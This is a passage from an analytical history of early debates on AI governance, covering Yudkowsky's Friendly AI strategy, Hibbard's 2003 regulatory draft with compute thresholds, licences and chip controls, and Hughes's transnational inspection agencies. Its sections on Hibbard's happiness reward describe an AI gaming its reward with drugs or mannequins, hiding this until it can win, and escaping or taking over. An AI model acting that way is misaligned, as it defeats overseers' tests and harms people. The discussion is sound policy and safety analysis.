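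The best evidence against this approach comes from Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which reported that as of 2006 the AI research community did not see Friendly AI as part of its problem. His literature search turned up mostly short, non-technical papers with no references in common except Asimov. He guessed that decades of broken promises had made researchers wary of discussing human-level AI, let alone how to make it safe. He mentioned one exception, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, which had a section on the ethics and risks of AI. The brightest researchers were also spending their careers improving techniques that he considered unsuitable for Friendly AI, including some of the most powerful ones. Users of a neural network, for instance, could not tell how the network reached its decisions.

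His argument about hardware also undermines the premise. If faster computers reduce the skill needed to build AI, the lead may go to whoever can buy the most computers. Yudkowsky admitted that if money mattered more than intelligence, safety would depend on how widely a workable theory had spread. Hibbard added that the companies and governments that own the largest machines, rather than the researchers they employ, would choose the AI's values. The premise is most plausible while AI is barely possible and only exceptional people can build it. Even then, it shows only that these people could handle safety if they wanted to.

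### Expert review boards

A board of eminent scientists seems less crude than a statute. Yudkowsky accepted that such a board could do some good even if its members understood Friendly AI no better than the average researcher, provided that at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He weighed this benefit against the chaos the board might cause by enforcing its ideas on all the other projects. He also asked why a committee that could not solve the problem of AI would be able to solve Friendliness.

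His condition is easier to meet when there are more projects. Suppose, for illustration, that each leading project independently has a 5 per cent chance of being less competent than the board. The chance that at least one falls below the board's level is about 14 per cent with three projects, 40 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with fifty. If a single bad project can cause a catastrophe, the weakest project matters more than the average one, so a board is more useful when there are many projects.

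The condition also depends on ranking everyone on a single scale of competence. Reviewers regularly catch mistakes that cleverer authors have missed, because they see the work fresh and have no stake in it. A brilliant team may also be in a hurry. A board that could only demand reasons, or order a delay until it got them, would need less expertise than one that dictated how the AI's goals should work. Yudkowsky's objection is persuasive against the second kind of board, which is the kind he had in mind.

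### The missing "we"

Joy had written repeatedly that "we" must relinquish dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity is not united enough to act as a "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could end world hunger a lot more easily. At most, he argued, the United States and most other countries might adopt a ban. Computing power would keep growing, and AI would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who hoped to halt the growth of computing should first try to get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

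He thought relinquishment could sometimes work. Protesters can keep genetically modified food or human cloning from becoming common, and that may be all they want. But he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", meaning that a ban fails if anyone succeeds in developing them even once. The example of modified food, which Brown and Duguid had found encouraging, would therefore not have reassured him.

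A failed ban would also do damage by stopping the theory of Friendly AI from spreading through universities, driving projects out of public view and handing the lead to people less likely to care about safety. Yudkowsky told the Extropian who had asked developers to slow down that he would want an explanation of why doing so reduces risk, at least as detailed as his own explanation of why it increases risk.

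The prediction that AI development will move from states to someone's basement assumes that AI will need no more computing power than a private individual will soon own. If the leading systems always need the largest machines available, those enforcing a ban would have far fewer people to watch. Yudkowsky also equated halting Moore's law with a worldwide move away from computing. But existing chips would keep running if faster ones were no longer made, and stopping their production would mainly require control of a small number of very expensive factories. That would still be extremely difficult, but less so than persuading all of humanity to give up computing.

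By 2008 Yudkowsky was slightly more relaxed about controls on hardware. He still would not rely on regulating supercomputers, because laptops would eventually match them, and he would not support such a rule himself. But he could imagine effective rules for the few most expensive machines, and he would not put much effort into opposing them because he did not expect Friendly AI researchers to need those machines. As Bostrom had done for nanotechnology, he drew a contrast with nuclear weapons, since the raw material of AI is already in watches, phones and dishwashers. He asked readers to imagine a world where cars and ships ran on small lumps of enriched uranium before the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of a chain reaction, and where only a gap in people's knowledge had kept them safe.

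### Selective support

SIAI took the remaining option, which was to speed up the technology it preferred. Yudkowsky recommended this to anyone who wanted to change the order in which technologies arrive. A ban or a law achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, but research benefits from each new supporter. This is a sound reason for a small group to start a research charity, even if its members also want a regulator.

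The benefit depends on what the charity accelerates. SIAI meant to build AI as well as make it safe, and its progress in building AI could help a competitor who had no interest in safety. Persuading other projects also required a theory they could use. In 2012 the philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, compared its heuristics to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high" and complained that they gave "no practical advice". He wanted to know where a programmer should begin. Allen was discussing a short chapter and not the whole theory, but this was a discouraging reaction from an interested reader eleven years after SIAI had started trying to persuade other projects.

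SIAI's plan also raised the question of who would supervise it. A charity that created the first superhuman AI, which Yudkowsky thought might become a "Sysop" running the solar system, would have done something more consequential than any regulator ever has. Yudkowsky answered "Absolutely nobody!" to the question of who he was to decide what Friendliness meant. A finished Friendly AI would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from another human, so the check on SIAI's power would be part of the machine. But if no court could verify that programmers had built such a machine properly, SIAI's donors and everyone else affected by it couldn't verify it either.

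### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky put these arguments into a more general form by sorting strategies according to how many people have to cooperate.

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector or small group can ruin it. Halting a technology altogether usually falls here. He thought such strategies unworkable, though people kept proposing them.
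- A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. Slowing a dangerous technology is an example. It sometimes works, given decades of effort and some luck, but he advised people not to bother unless they would devote their whole lives to it.
- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place. Speeding up a desirable technology is an example. Raising $100 million is hard, he wrote, but much easier than bringing about a global political change.

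Which strategy can work depends on what AIs turn out to be capable of. Yudkowsky described four possibilities.

| What a hostile AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Strategy required |
|---|---|---|
| The first one cannot cause a global catastrophe | Many of them can protect people against a hostile minority | Majoritarian |
| The first one cannot cause a global catastrophe | Even one, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile AIs | Local and easy |
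| The first one past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | The first one past the threshold can prevent hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | Local and very difficult |
| A single one can wipe out humanity despite the Friendly AIs | None can stop researchers from building one AI after another | Unanimous, and so hopeless |

In the majoritarian case, legislators could require researchers to publish their strategies for Friendliness, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage. Yudkowsky thought such laws would miss some mistakes but might be enough if most AIs turned out Friendly. This is a considerable change from 2001. A disclosure rule does not prescribe an "unbreakable" design, and a court can easily establish whether a laboratory has published its plan.

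However, he thought the difficult local case the most likely, because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence. One reason was the threshold he saw in self-improvement, like that of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. The series 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … sums to 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 improvements, after which progress stops. If each improvement instead leads to 1.0006 others, the total grows without limit. The two ratios differ by only about 0.12 per cent. But the calculation assumes a constant ratio, and a real AI might use up the easy improvements first.

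In another of his examples, which doesn't depend on runaway growth, one AI works out how proteins fold three days before its competitor, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses that technology to shut the competitor down.

If a single defector could cause a global catastrophe, most of the institutions people had proposed would be of little use. Liability law would not help if the first accident killed everyone who could sue, and an inspectorate would fail if it missed even one project. The first project to finish would matter more than any government. Yudkowsky thought that whether a single defector could do this depended on the technology, and that no human decision could change it.

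People can still influence how many defectors there are and how rushed they are. A law that closed half the careless projects would fall far short of unanimity, but it would make a careful project more likely to finish first. Yudkowsky's scheme leaves out such partial gains because it classifies strategies by whether they can succeed outright. This is odd, because he had told the Extropians in 2001 that nobody could eliminate existential risk and that the aim was to minimise it.

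He allowed that he might be wrong about the jumps. He wanted a strategy that would leave people no worse off if AI developed slowly, in which case it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. An AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump would probably also stay Friendly through a gradual rise.

### How the view had moved by 2010

In 2001 Yudkowsky called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility" and explained its appeal as an emotional reaction to risk. In their 2010 paper for SIAI, he and his colleagues still called Friendly AI the institute's primary approach, but they objected to controls less strongly. They wrote that AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it offers would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce", which is also true of many treaties that governments have signed.

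They also wrote that society as a whole ultimately has to deal with major technological risks. Their research agenda included "institutional improvements": better forecasting, ways of combining expert opinions, methods for international cooperation on AI, and ways to avoid an arms race in which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. In 2001 the danger of such a race had appeared mainly as a limit on how long a controlled ascent could last. They wanted people to study cooperation before anyone designed an institution for it, and they did not propose an agency, a licence or an inspection system.

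SIAI had also become more modest about its own role. Yudkowsky and colleagues said that it was too small to do all the necessary research and that it aimed to "seed" programmes elsewhere through visiting fellows, annual Singularity Summit conferences, and papers with outside co-authors. Their list of plans did not include building the AI.

Yudkowsky's own position had changed less than the paper suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he did not particularly expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". SIAI had by then become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did not call for an international treaty until years later.

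## Bill Hibbard's regulator: a computing threshold, licences and inspectors

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whose book *Super-Intelligent Machines* came out in 2002, was a persistent critic of SIAI. Throughout May 2003 he argued on SL4 and a second mailing list for a government agency to regulate AI, until Yudkowsky challenged him to say what the agency would enforce. In a single email, Hibbard proposed a computing threshold, licences, inspectors inside design teams and controls on chips.

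### Who would choose the AI's values

Yudkowsky had relied on the brightest researchers to make AI safe. Hibbard, in his critique of 9 May, agreed that the breakthroughs would come from individual researchers, many of whom would want AI to serve everyone. But he expected them to lose control of their ideas. Researchers might publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, or a government might seize them, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on $5 billion computers belonging to rich organisations rather than on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Corporations would build AIs to seek profit, and governments would build them to seek political and military power.

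Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement could force the organisations building advanced AI to protect everyone's interests. He wanted the movement to bring about an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments restrain makers of dangerous cars and household chemicals. He was roughly right that advanced AI would need expensive hardware, since the leading developers now spend billions of dollars on their computers. His comparison with cars is weaker, because regulators learned from accidents what makes a car dangerous.

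Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones. People who fought over an AI's values without that knowledge were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because the AI would not do what they thought they had told it to. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason, which he had also given in 2001, was that they let people build an AI by brute force. That is a good argument for a computing threshold, although Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion.

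He also listed six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory.
- AIs arrive gradually, with no hard takeoff and no "first" AI.
- Anyone can give an AI any morality they like.
- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
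- The conflict of interest between society and the builders matters more than the builders' greater competence.

Hibbard answered on 11 May that he had never thought an AI's goals would be short-term or that making one safe would be easy. He did expect powerful organisations to obtain the essential algorithms, because nobody had managed to keep important algorithms secret for long. He also pointed out that government workers already regulated the design and operation of nuclear plants. This analogy only partly supports his case, since engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave and nobody in 2003 could do the same for an AI's goals. Even without such calculations, an inspector could notice that a project had run no tests or that its developers could not explain its design.

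### Between a ban and no rules

On 26 May Hibbard set out three possible policies. Governments could prohibit AI, as Joy had proposed; leave it unregulated, as Hibbard took SIAI and most SL4 members to want; or regulate it. He considered a ban impossible and put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, but gave no calculation for this figure. The estimate matters because even a clumsy regulator is worth having if disaster is almost certain without one, but the harm it could do is a greater concern if careful volunteers have a fair chance of succeeding.

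Hibbard did not want a law immediately, because he thought real machine intelligence was decades off and regulation would be counterproductive while researchers had only experiments. He also expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, because a machine would need long experience to acquire good judgment. He thought voters would become frightened during that time and demand action. Goertzel had suggested in the same discussion that the dispute was mainly about how fast AI would take off.

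Hibbard also responded to objections to regulation. One was that government employees were too stupid to understand AI. He replied that government employees had included the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would in any case have to satisfy the regulators that their systems were safe, as they do with other dangerous technologies.

A more serious objection was that regulation would slow the projects that obeyed it and let an outlaw win. Hibbard replied that an outlaw would also be slowed by having to hide its computers, designers and network access. The government could also outspend it. He put the US federal budget at about $2.3 trillion. One per cent of that would have been $23 billion a year, more than ten times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, unadjusted for inflation.

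Hibbard had fewer proposals for dealing with countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the world would become more democratic and cooperative, and that the democracies, being richer, would build advanced AI first. He also expected AIs to design successors too complex for human regulators to understand, but thought people could trust safe AIs to check one another's designs. A mistake in one of the first approvals could therefore spread to every later design.

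### The draft rule

Yudkowsky's challenge, also posted on 26 May, was to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He wrote that every advocate of AI regulation had so far failed to answer. Hibbard replied three days later. He first warned that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to refine his ideas.

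Hibbard's rule applied to any artefact that implemented learning and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. He defined "learning" as a change over time in how a system responds to inputs. A machine covered by the rule had to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", or source of reward. A separate program, trained on examples by experts in human behaviour, would measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

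Hibbard guessed, from various experts' opinions, that N might be 10¹⁵, or a million billion. He wanted the number to be high enough to exclude weather forecasting and low enough to include any machine with much more than human intelligence. Some "mundane" learning programs might need more computing power than this without any danger of becoming intelligent. Their owners could apply for exemptions case by case, and inspectors would check how they used the machines. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

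Hibbard's proposal answers the first half of the challenge, Yudkowsky's doubt in 2001 that a court could verify compliance. A court could measure a computer's speed fairly easily, and could at least examine which program supplied the rewards. The threshold would also let the regulator ignore almost everyone who wrote software.

The wording had two gaps. A developer could train a system with approval and then freeze it so that its responses no longer changed. Under Hibbard's definition, the frozen system would no longer be "learning", and anyone who obtained a copy could run it on a machine of any size. Developers release many of today's AI models in roughly this form. N also limited a machine's speed rather than its total computation. A computer running at half of N does as much in two years as one running at N does in one, so a developer could stay just below the threshold and run the machine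 for longer. Most thresholds that governments have adopted since 2023 instead count the total computation used in training.

### A government project or licensed ones

Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule, as points on a spectrum. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the threshold. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, since only the government may build nuclear weapons, although contractors take part. The project could employ people from private companies and run several competing designs, as the Manhattan Project did with its two types of bomb. Its huge resources would also draw talented designers away from outlaw projects.

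The looser version kept the government project but let others apply for licences. Each licensed project would have inspectors embedded in its design team, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of every design.

The strict version, a state monopoly, conflicts with Hibbard's own warning of 9 May that governments would build AIs to serve political and military power. The government would also be judging its own work. The United States had already tried this with nuclear power, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted and regulated the industry. The National Academies could give an outside opinion, but they only advise the government and cannot stop it. Hibbard relied on the public movement to keep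 the government honest, so his plan needed the movement to stay strong long after it got the law passed.

Licensing avoids a monopoly and gives the regulator several designs to compare. Embedded inspectors would also learn much more than visitors who saw only what a company had prepared for them. But inspectors who spend years inside a team may come to share its hopes. Hibbard did not say who would employ the inspectors, how often they would move between projects or whether they could order work to stop.

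### Chips, informers and a treaty

Hibbard wanted the authorities to look for computing resources and expert designers rather than monitor code. In October 2000 Brian Atkins, a director of SIAI, had mocked the idea of policing AI research by asking whether the government would watch every line of code that every hacker typed.

Chips were widely available in 2003, but relatively few factories made them. Hibbard noted that companies were already discussing how to use this to put copyright protection into every chip. He opposed their plan, but thought something very similar could control AI. Each chip above a certain speed would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a tightly coupled problem, one whose parts constantly have to exchange results. The chip would then stop working unless it had an inspection certificate.

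Hibbard set the limit for a single chip at N/M, with M equal to 1,000 or 10,000. A stricter option was to forbid open sales of chips above the limit and supply them only to certified, inspected server centres. He admitted this would distort the computer industry, but thought the distortion tolerable because most computing power was moving to central servers anyway.

An outlaw could avoid both controls by using slower chips. With M at 1,000, the outlaw needs 1,000 chips running at the limit to reach N, or 2,000 running at half the limit. With M at 10,000, the outlaw needs 10,000 or 20,000. A larger M makes evasion harder, because the outlaw has to connect more chips and keep them exchanging data, but it also restricts more ordinary products.

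The police would also recruit informers. Hibbard argued that an ambitious AI project could hardly stay secret from everyone around it, and that outlaws take bribes, quarrel and turn each other in. This is plausible for a criminal group in a country with honest police, a condition Hibbard stated. A secret project protected by a state is harder to penetrate. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

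Hibbard also wanted international treaties, like those on certain types of weapons, to prohibit the military use of learning machines above N and set up bodies like the IAEA to coordinate regulation and inspection. He did not say what would happen to a state that refused to admit inspectors. His strict version would have made such treaties harder to negotiate, because other governments might well see an American state monopoly on the most powerful AI as a weapons programme, whatever its charter said.

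### How the numbers have aged

Hibbard thought it overwhelmingly likely that the first machine intelligence would appear in a large facility, and he linked to a photograph of one, the Earth Simulator. This Japanese climate computer was then the fastest in the world and ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, 4 per cent of the threshold N. His rule would therefore not have applied to any machine then in existence, which fitted his wish to leave current research alone.

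| Machine or limit | Operations per second | Number needed to reach N |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 games console (2000) | 6 × 10⁹ | about 160,000 |
| Chip limit if M is 10,000 | 10¹¹ | 10,000 |
| Chip limit if M is 1,000 | 10¹² | 1,000 |
| PlayStation 5 games console (2020) | 10¹³ | about 100 |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 4 × 10¹³ | 25 |
| Nvidia H100 AI chip (2022) | 10¹⁵ | 1 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, a 25-fold increase takes about seven years. It came sooner, in 2008, when a computer at an American weapons laboratory passed 10¹⁵ operations per second, though nobody thought that machine was close to human intelligence.

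Nvidia rates one H100 chip at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers often use. The speed of a single H100 is therefore roughly N, the computing power Hibbard wanted to regulate, and exceeds his chip limit by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In 2024 the company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, with a combined speed of about 100,000 times N on the same measure.

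The comparison depends on what counts as an operation, which Hibbard did not define. The Earth Simulator's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which handles more precise numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at no more than about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second by that measure, so it would take 15 of them to reach N.

Hibbard's limit on single chips has held up less well. He believed that the technology behind Moore's law would stop improving at about 10¹² operations per second, and that chips of that speed would give people all the graphics and sound they needed. The PlayStation 5 is about ten times as fast. If a legislature had written his figures into law in 2003, it would have had to raise them repeatedly or require certificates for game consoles. His method of regulating chips has held up better than his figures, because the most advanced chips still come from very few factories.

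### The cases Hibbard raised himself

Hibbard ended his account of enforcement with three "wild cards" that could upset it. In the first, a new technology such as quantum computing lets anyone with $100 million build devices capable of 10³⁰ operations per second, 10¹⁵ times the threshold. This would put AI within reach of thousands of rich people and companies at once.

In the second, Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, achieves human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations per second. That equals the lower of Hibbard's two chip limits, so one chip from an ordinary shop would be enough. This is probably the greatest difficulty for any computing threshold. Better hardware creates pressure to raise the threshold because ordinary machines keep reaching it, while better algorithms create pressure to lower it because a dangerous system needs less computing power. To account for both, a regulator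 would have to know how efficient the best secret algorithm was.

In the third, Saddam Hussein spends four truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The consoles would have had a combined speed of about 6 × 10¹⁵, six times N, although each was more than ten times slower than the lower chip limit. Running one problem across all of them would have been very difficult with the network hardware of the time, and somebody would have noticed the order.

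Hibbard did not claim to have an answer to these cases. He wrote that no plan could meet every contingency and that governments that rehearse such scenarios usually fail to anticipate what really happens, so the strategy had to be adaptable. But his draft contained no procedure for changing N. An agency that could revise N each year would have solved part of the problem, though it would have had to fight the industry every year.

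### Human happiness as a legal requirement

Yudkowsky replied within two hours and attacked the value that the rule required. In the reply, which Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy a program trained to recognise happy faces and voices by giving everyone "euphoride", an imaginary drug, or by replacing humanity with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the AI would appear to work until it had the physical power to do this and expected to win. If so, the embedded inspectors would not help, because the AI would pass every test they could safely run.

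Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and that it would learn to associate human happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, who at first responds to warmth and milk and later comes to love its mother. He wrote that the happiness in his wife's voice moved him but never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

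The two men resumed the argument in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk. In it he quoted a 2001 article by Hibbard and asked whether the AI it described would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would recognise people better than humans do and could not mistake a tiny picture for a person. He also pointed out that he had revised the design in 2004 so that the AI keeps relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, and the humans it currently recognises correct it by agreeing or disagreeing.

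Yudkowsky replied that the AI is not "fooled", because it is the code itself and is not asked to judge whether the code matches what the programmers meant. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular faces, so nobody gets the chance to show it that they do not count, and that by the time it can make them, they vastly outnumber the people frowning at it. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

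Yudkowsky has the stronger argument. A machine may know that a mannequin is not a person and still pursue whatever its reward program counts as happiness. Developers have since repeatedly met milder forms of this problem, which they call reward hacking. Hibbard's revision helps while people control the corrections. But an AI that gains reward from happy humans also gains by influencing who counts as human, and any mannequins included in that group would never disagree with it. Hibbard was not persuaded, and Yudkowsky's later post *Magical Categories* quotes him complaining of a "preference for drama over reason".

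Although the required value fails, the draft's threshold, licences, inspectors and chip controls would work in the same way if the law demanded some other proof of safety, or simply let the agency refuse a licence. The exchange does support Yudkowsky's older warning against putting a theory of safety into a statute, because a legislature that consulted both men would have heard one expert demand the design that the other wanted to prohibit. Yudkowsky remarked that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's type of reinforcement learning as "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that this would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

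### Whether voters should decide

A disagreement about democracy underlay the technical dispute. Hibbard ended his draft by appealing to the consent of the governed. He wrote that people resist changes forced on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should also let the public take part. He expected some rich and powerful institution to create the Singularity and pass on its own values. He thought the only safe candidate was a democratic government under pressure from an aggressive public movement.

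Yudkowsky replied that democracy has "known bugs" and does not make anyone infallible. He wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, another member of SL4, doubted that people who could not find Iraq on a map deserved a say. Hibbard later posted both messages on his website as examples of contempt for ordinary people, and compared the attitudes in them to those of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

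The two sides were partly answering different questions. A vote can show whether people want nuclear power, for example, but it can't establish whether a reactor design works. Hibbard's scheme allowed for this by leaving the designs to inspectors and scientists. Yudkowsky's point about competence would have been stronger if SIAI had offered the public another way to check whether SIAI was competent.

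### The search for a public movement

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard broadened the case for the proposal. He argued that human societies had slowly moved toward equality partly because people have roughly equal intelligence, and that machines far more intelligent than humans would end that balance and give their owners enormous power. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine might know everyone in the world, and so be able to predict and manipulate politics and markets.

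In the paper, regulation was to begin as machines crossed "the threshold level of human intelligence", with no number attached. That threshold is closer to what Hibbard cared about than operations per second, but much harder to measure. The paper had no chip controls, but he added public research funding to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones, and treaties to spread both the rules and the benefits. His new reason not to wait was that technical progress would make secret projects ever easier, and he thought regulated superintelligent machines would be the best means of detecting them.

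He had also changed the required value again, so that machines were now to serve people's long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. They were to give priority to the least happy, a principle he took from the philosopher John Rawls. He noticed that this might lead a machine to kill people who were inconsolably unhappy, so he proposed that machines continue to count people after they died, at the maximum level of unhappiness. Such rules would be hard to draft, because each new clause can create a case that needs another. Hibbard concluded that a political process would have to settle such questions.

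In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard doubted that SIAI, a small charity, could build advanced AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was treated this way. But Hibbard also noted that many publications on cryptography had followed and that the government had more or less given up suppressing them.

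The public movement did not appear, and even the people most interested in the subject gave regulation little attention. SIAI co-sponsored a Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded SL4 the press release, which listed Kurzweil, Bostrom, Drexler and Thrun among the speakers. Three days before the event, Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that nobody on the programme was likely to advocate government regulation of intelligent machines. The programme did include a critic, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who would speak for a ban. Hibbard thought Bostrom might raise the subject but knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of regulating AI.

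He suggested inviting James Hughes. Hughes replied the same day, agreeing that the regulatory approach had received too little attention and proposing the law professor Gary Marchant as another speaker. He also argued that people would eventually call for a complete ban, and that supporters of the technology could head this off by proposing moderate rules first.

Hibbard also sent questions to the organisers. Kurzweil had written that a greater intelligence would always get around measures devised by a lesser one. In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether designers could prevent this by building an AI with no motive to get around the measures. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether SIAI meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce SIAI's design without governments.

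Hughes did get an invitation to the following Summit, in San Francisco. In his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), he said that machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within fifty years, and that people would have to take several steps to keep them from threatening everyone else.

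## Public agencies and courts for catastrophic technologies

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought a national regulator would not be enough. From 2001 he argued for transnational agencies that could inspect laboratories anywhere, and he published the full case in his 2007 chapter. Hibbard had also wanted an international inspection body, but had not said what would happen to a state that kept the inspectors out. Hughes proposed penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Others looked to the American government. Richard Posner, a federal judge, proposed expert bodies to review dangerous research, and in 2003 Congress passed a law that mentioned AI exceeding human capacity.

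### Hughes's case against bans and self-regulation

Hughes agreed with Joy about the dangers but thought governments could not and would not relinquish the technologies. They had never managed to prohibit nuclear or biological technology outright, because people wanted the peaceful uses. Like Reynolds, he also thought a ban would stop research on defences, since scientists cannot develop a vaccine against a pathogen they are not allowed to handle.

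He also took into account the natural dangers that technology might remove, such as new diseases and asteroid impacts. He wrote that, over several decades, renouncing technology might threaten humanity's existence more than developing it would. This is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause. An asteroid big enough to kill most people strikes about once in 50 to 100 million years (Parson 2007, *The Big One*), so delaying a defence by ten years would add at most about a one-in-five-million chance of such a strike.

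Hughes called professional codes "welcome first steps" that could buy time, especially if the leading countries also restricted exports. But he did not trust scientists, companies or individual governments to police themselves. In 2004 the Bush administration created an advisory board on biological research that terrorists might misuse, but its advice applied only to federally funded facilities in the United States. The recombinant DNA guidelines had the same limit almost thirty years earlier.

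### Inspectors backed by sanctions and force

The IAEA had failed wherever nobody compelled a state to cooperate, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Hughes therefore wanted new agreements to create agencies that could carry out surveillance within countries and across borders, and to specify what would trigger penalties.

One of his precedents was copyright. International agreements oblige governments to stop their own companies from infringing foreign patents and copyrights, and a government that fails to do so may face sanctions. States therefore already accept a duty to police private firms on behalf of foreigners. This duty would be harder to enforce against a secret AI project, because other countries would not know to complain until it succeeded, whereas a film studio can see pirated copies on sale.

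Hughes drew on the work of Marchant and Sylvester, two law professors at Arizona State University. In *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2006), they found that arms control treaties with their own oversight body had generally worked better than those without one. They contrasted the IAEA and the agency that oversees the chemical weapons treaty with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no such body. This finding supports Hughes's design, but they doubted that governments would negotiate anything so demanding over a danger that was still hypothetical. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer became feasible only after DuPont, the main manufacturer of the ozone-depleting chemicals, had found substitutes and agreed to stop production.

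They also described the United Nations' attempt to ban human cloning. Its members widely agreed that nobody should clone a human being, but some insisted on also banning cloned embryos for medical research. The effort ended in a non-binding resolution that passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, since governments might all oppose machines that escape human control and still disagree about which research leads to them.

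Marchant and Sylvester thought a framework convention might be the most sensible form for a nanotechnology agreement. Governments would at first promise little more than to keep negotiating, then add binding rules as the dangers became clearer. Hughes insisted that the whole regime had to exist before the threats emerged. The gradual approach would suit a soft takeoff, but a hard takeoff would happen before governments had agreed to binding rules.

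### Looking for AI that has no facility

Inspectors can find nuclear plants because the plants are large. Hughes thought that dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology could fit into far smaller buildings, so even "anytime, anywhere" inspections were losing their value. He wrote that the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" in AI research, and that surveillance would have to extend throughout the world's information infrastructure.

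He proposed building on the public and private groups that already tracked and fought computer viruses. These groups would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for "self-willed information architectures", meaning programs that had begun to pursue aims of their own. His model in medicine was the World Health Organization's outbreak network, which identifies new diseases and helps develop vaccines. For nanotechnology, he cited Freitas's proposal for satellites to detect the heat of runaway replicators.

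Security companies learn to recognise a virus by studying a copy, which somebody sends them after it has spread to many computers. An AI that had escaped and was copying itself might leave similar traces, but one still under development on a private computer would leave none. Hughes's network would therefore detect AIs only after they had escaped. The network would also need to know what to look for, and nobody in 2007 could describe how a self-willed program would differ from an ordinary one that moved a lot of data around.

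Hughes was largely wrong about facilities. Companies now train the most capable AI systems in data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which are about as easy to find as power stations. His remark fits a finished system better, because a thief can copy it onto other computers and run it with much less hardware than its developer needed to train it.

Hughes considered controls on equipment only in biology. The Harvard biologist George Church had suggested fitting every DNA synthesiser with an electronic locator and programming the machine not to make dangerous sequences. Manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Hughes did not extend Church's idea to AI, although Hibbard had suggested something similar for computer chips in 2003.

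Hughes also wanted agencies to scan scientific publications for worrying lines of research and to review some papers before publication. He pointed out that even Kurzweil and Joy had agreed on such a case in 2005, when they jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they considered a recipe for a weapon.

### A tax for safety research

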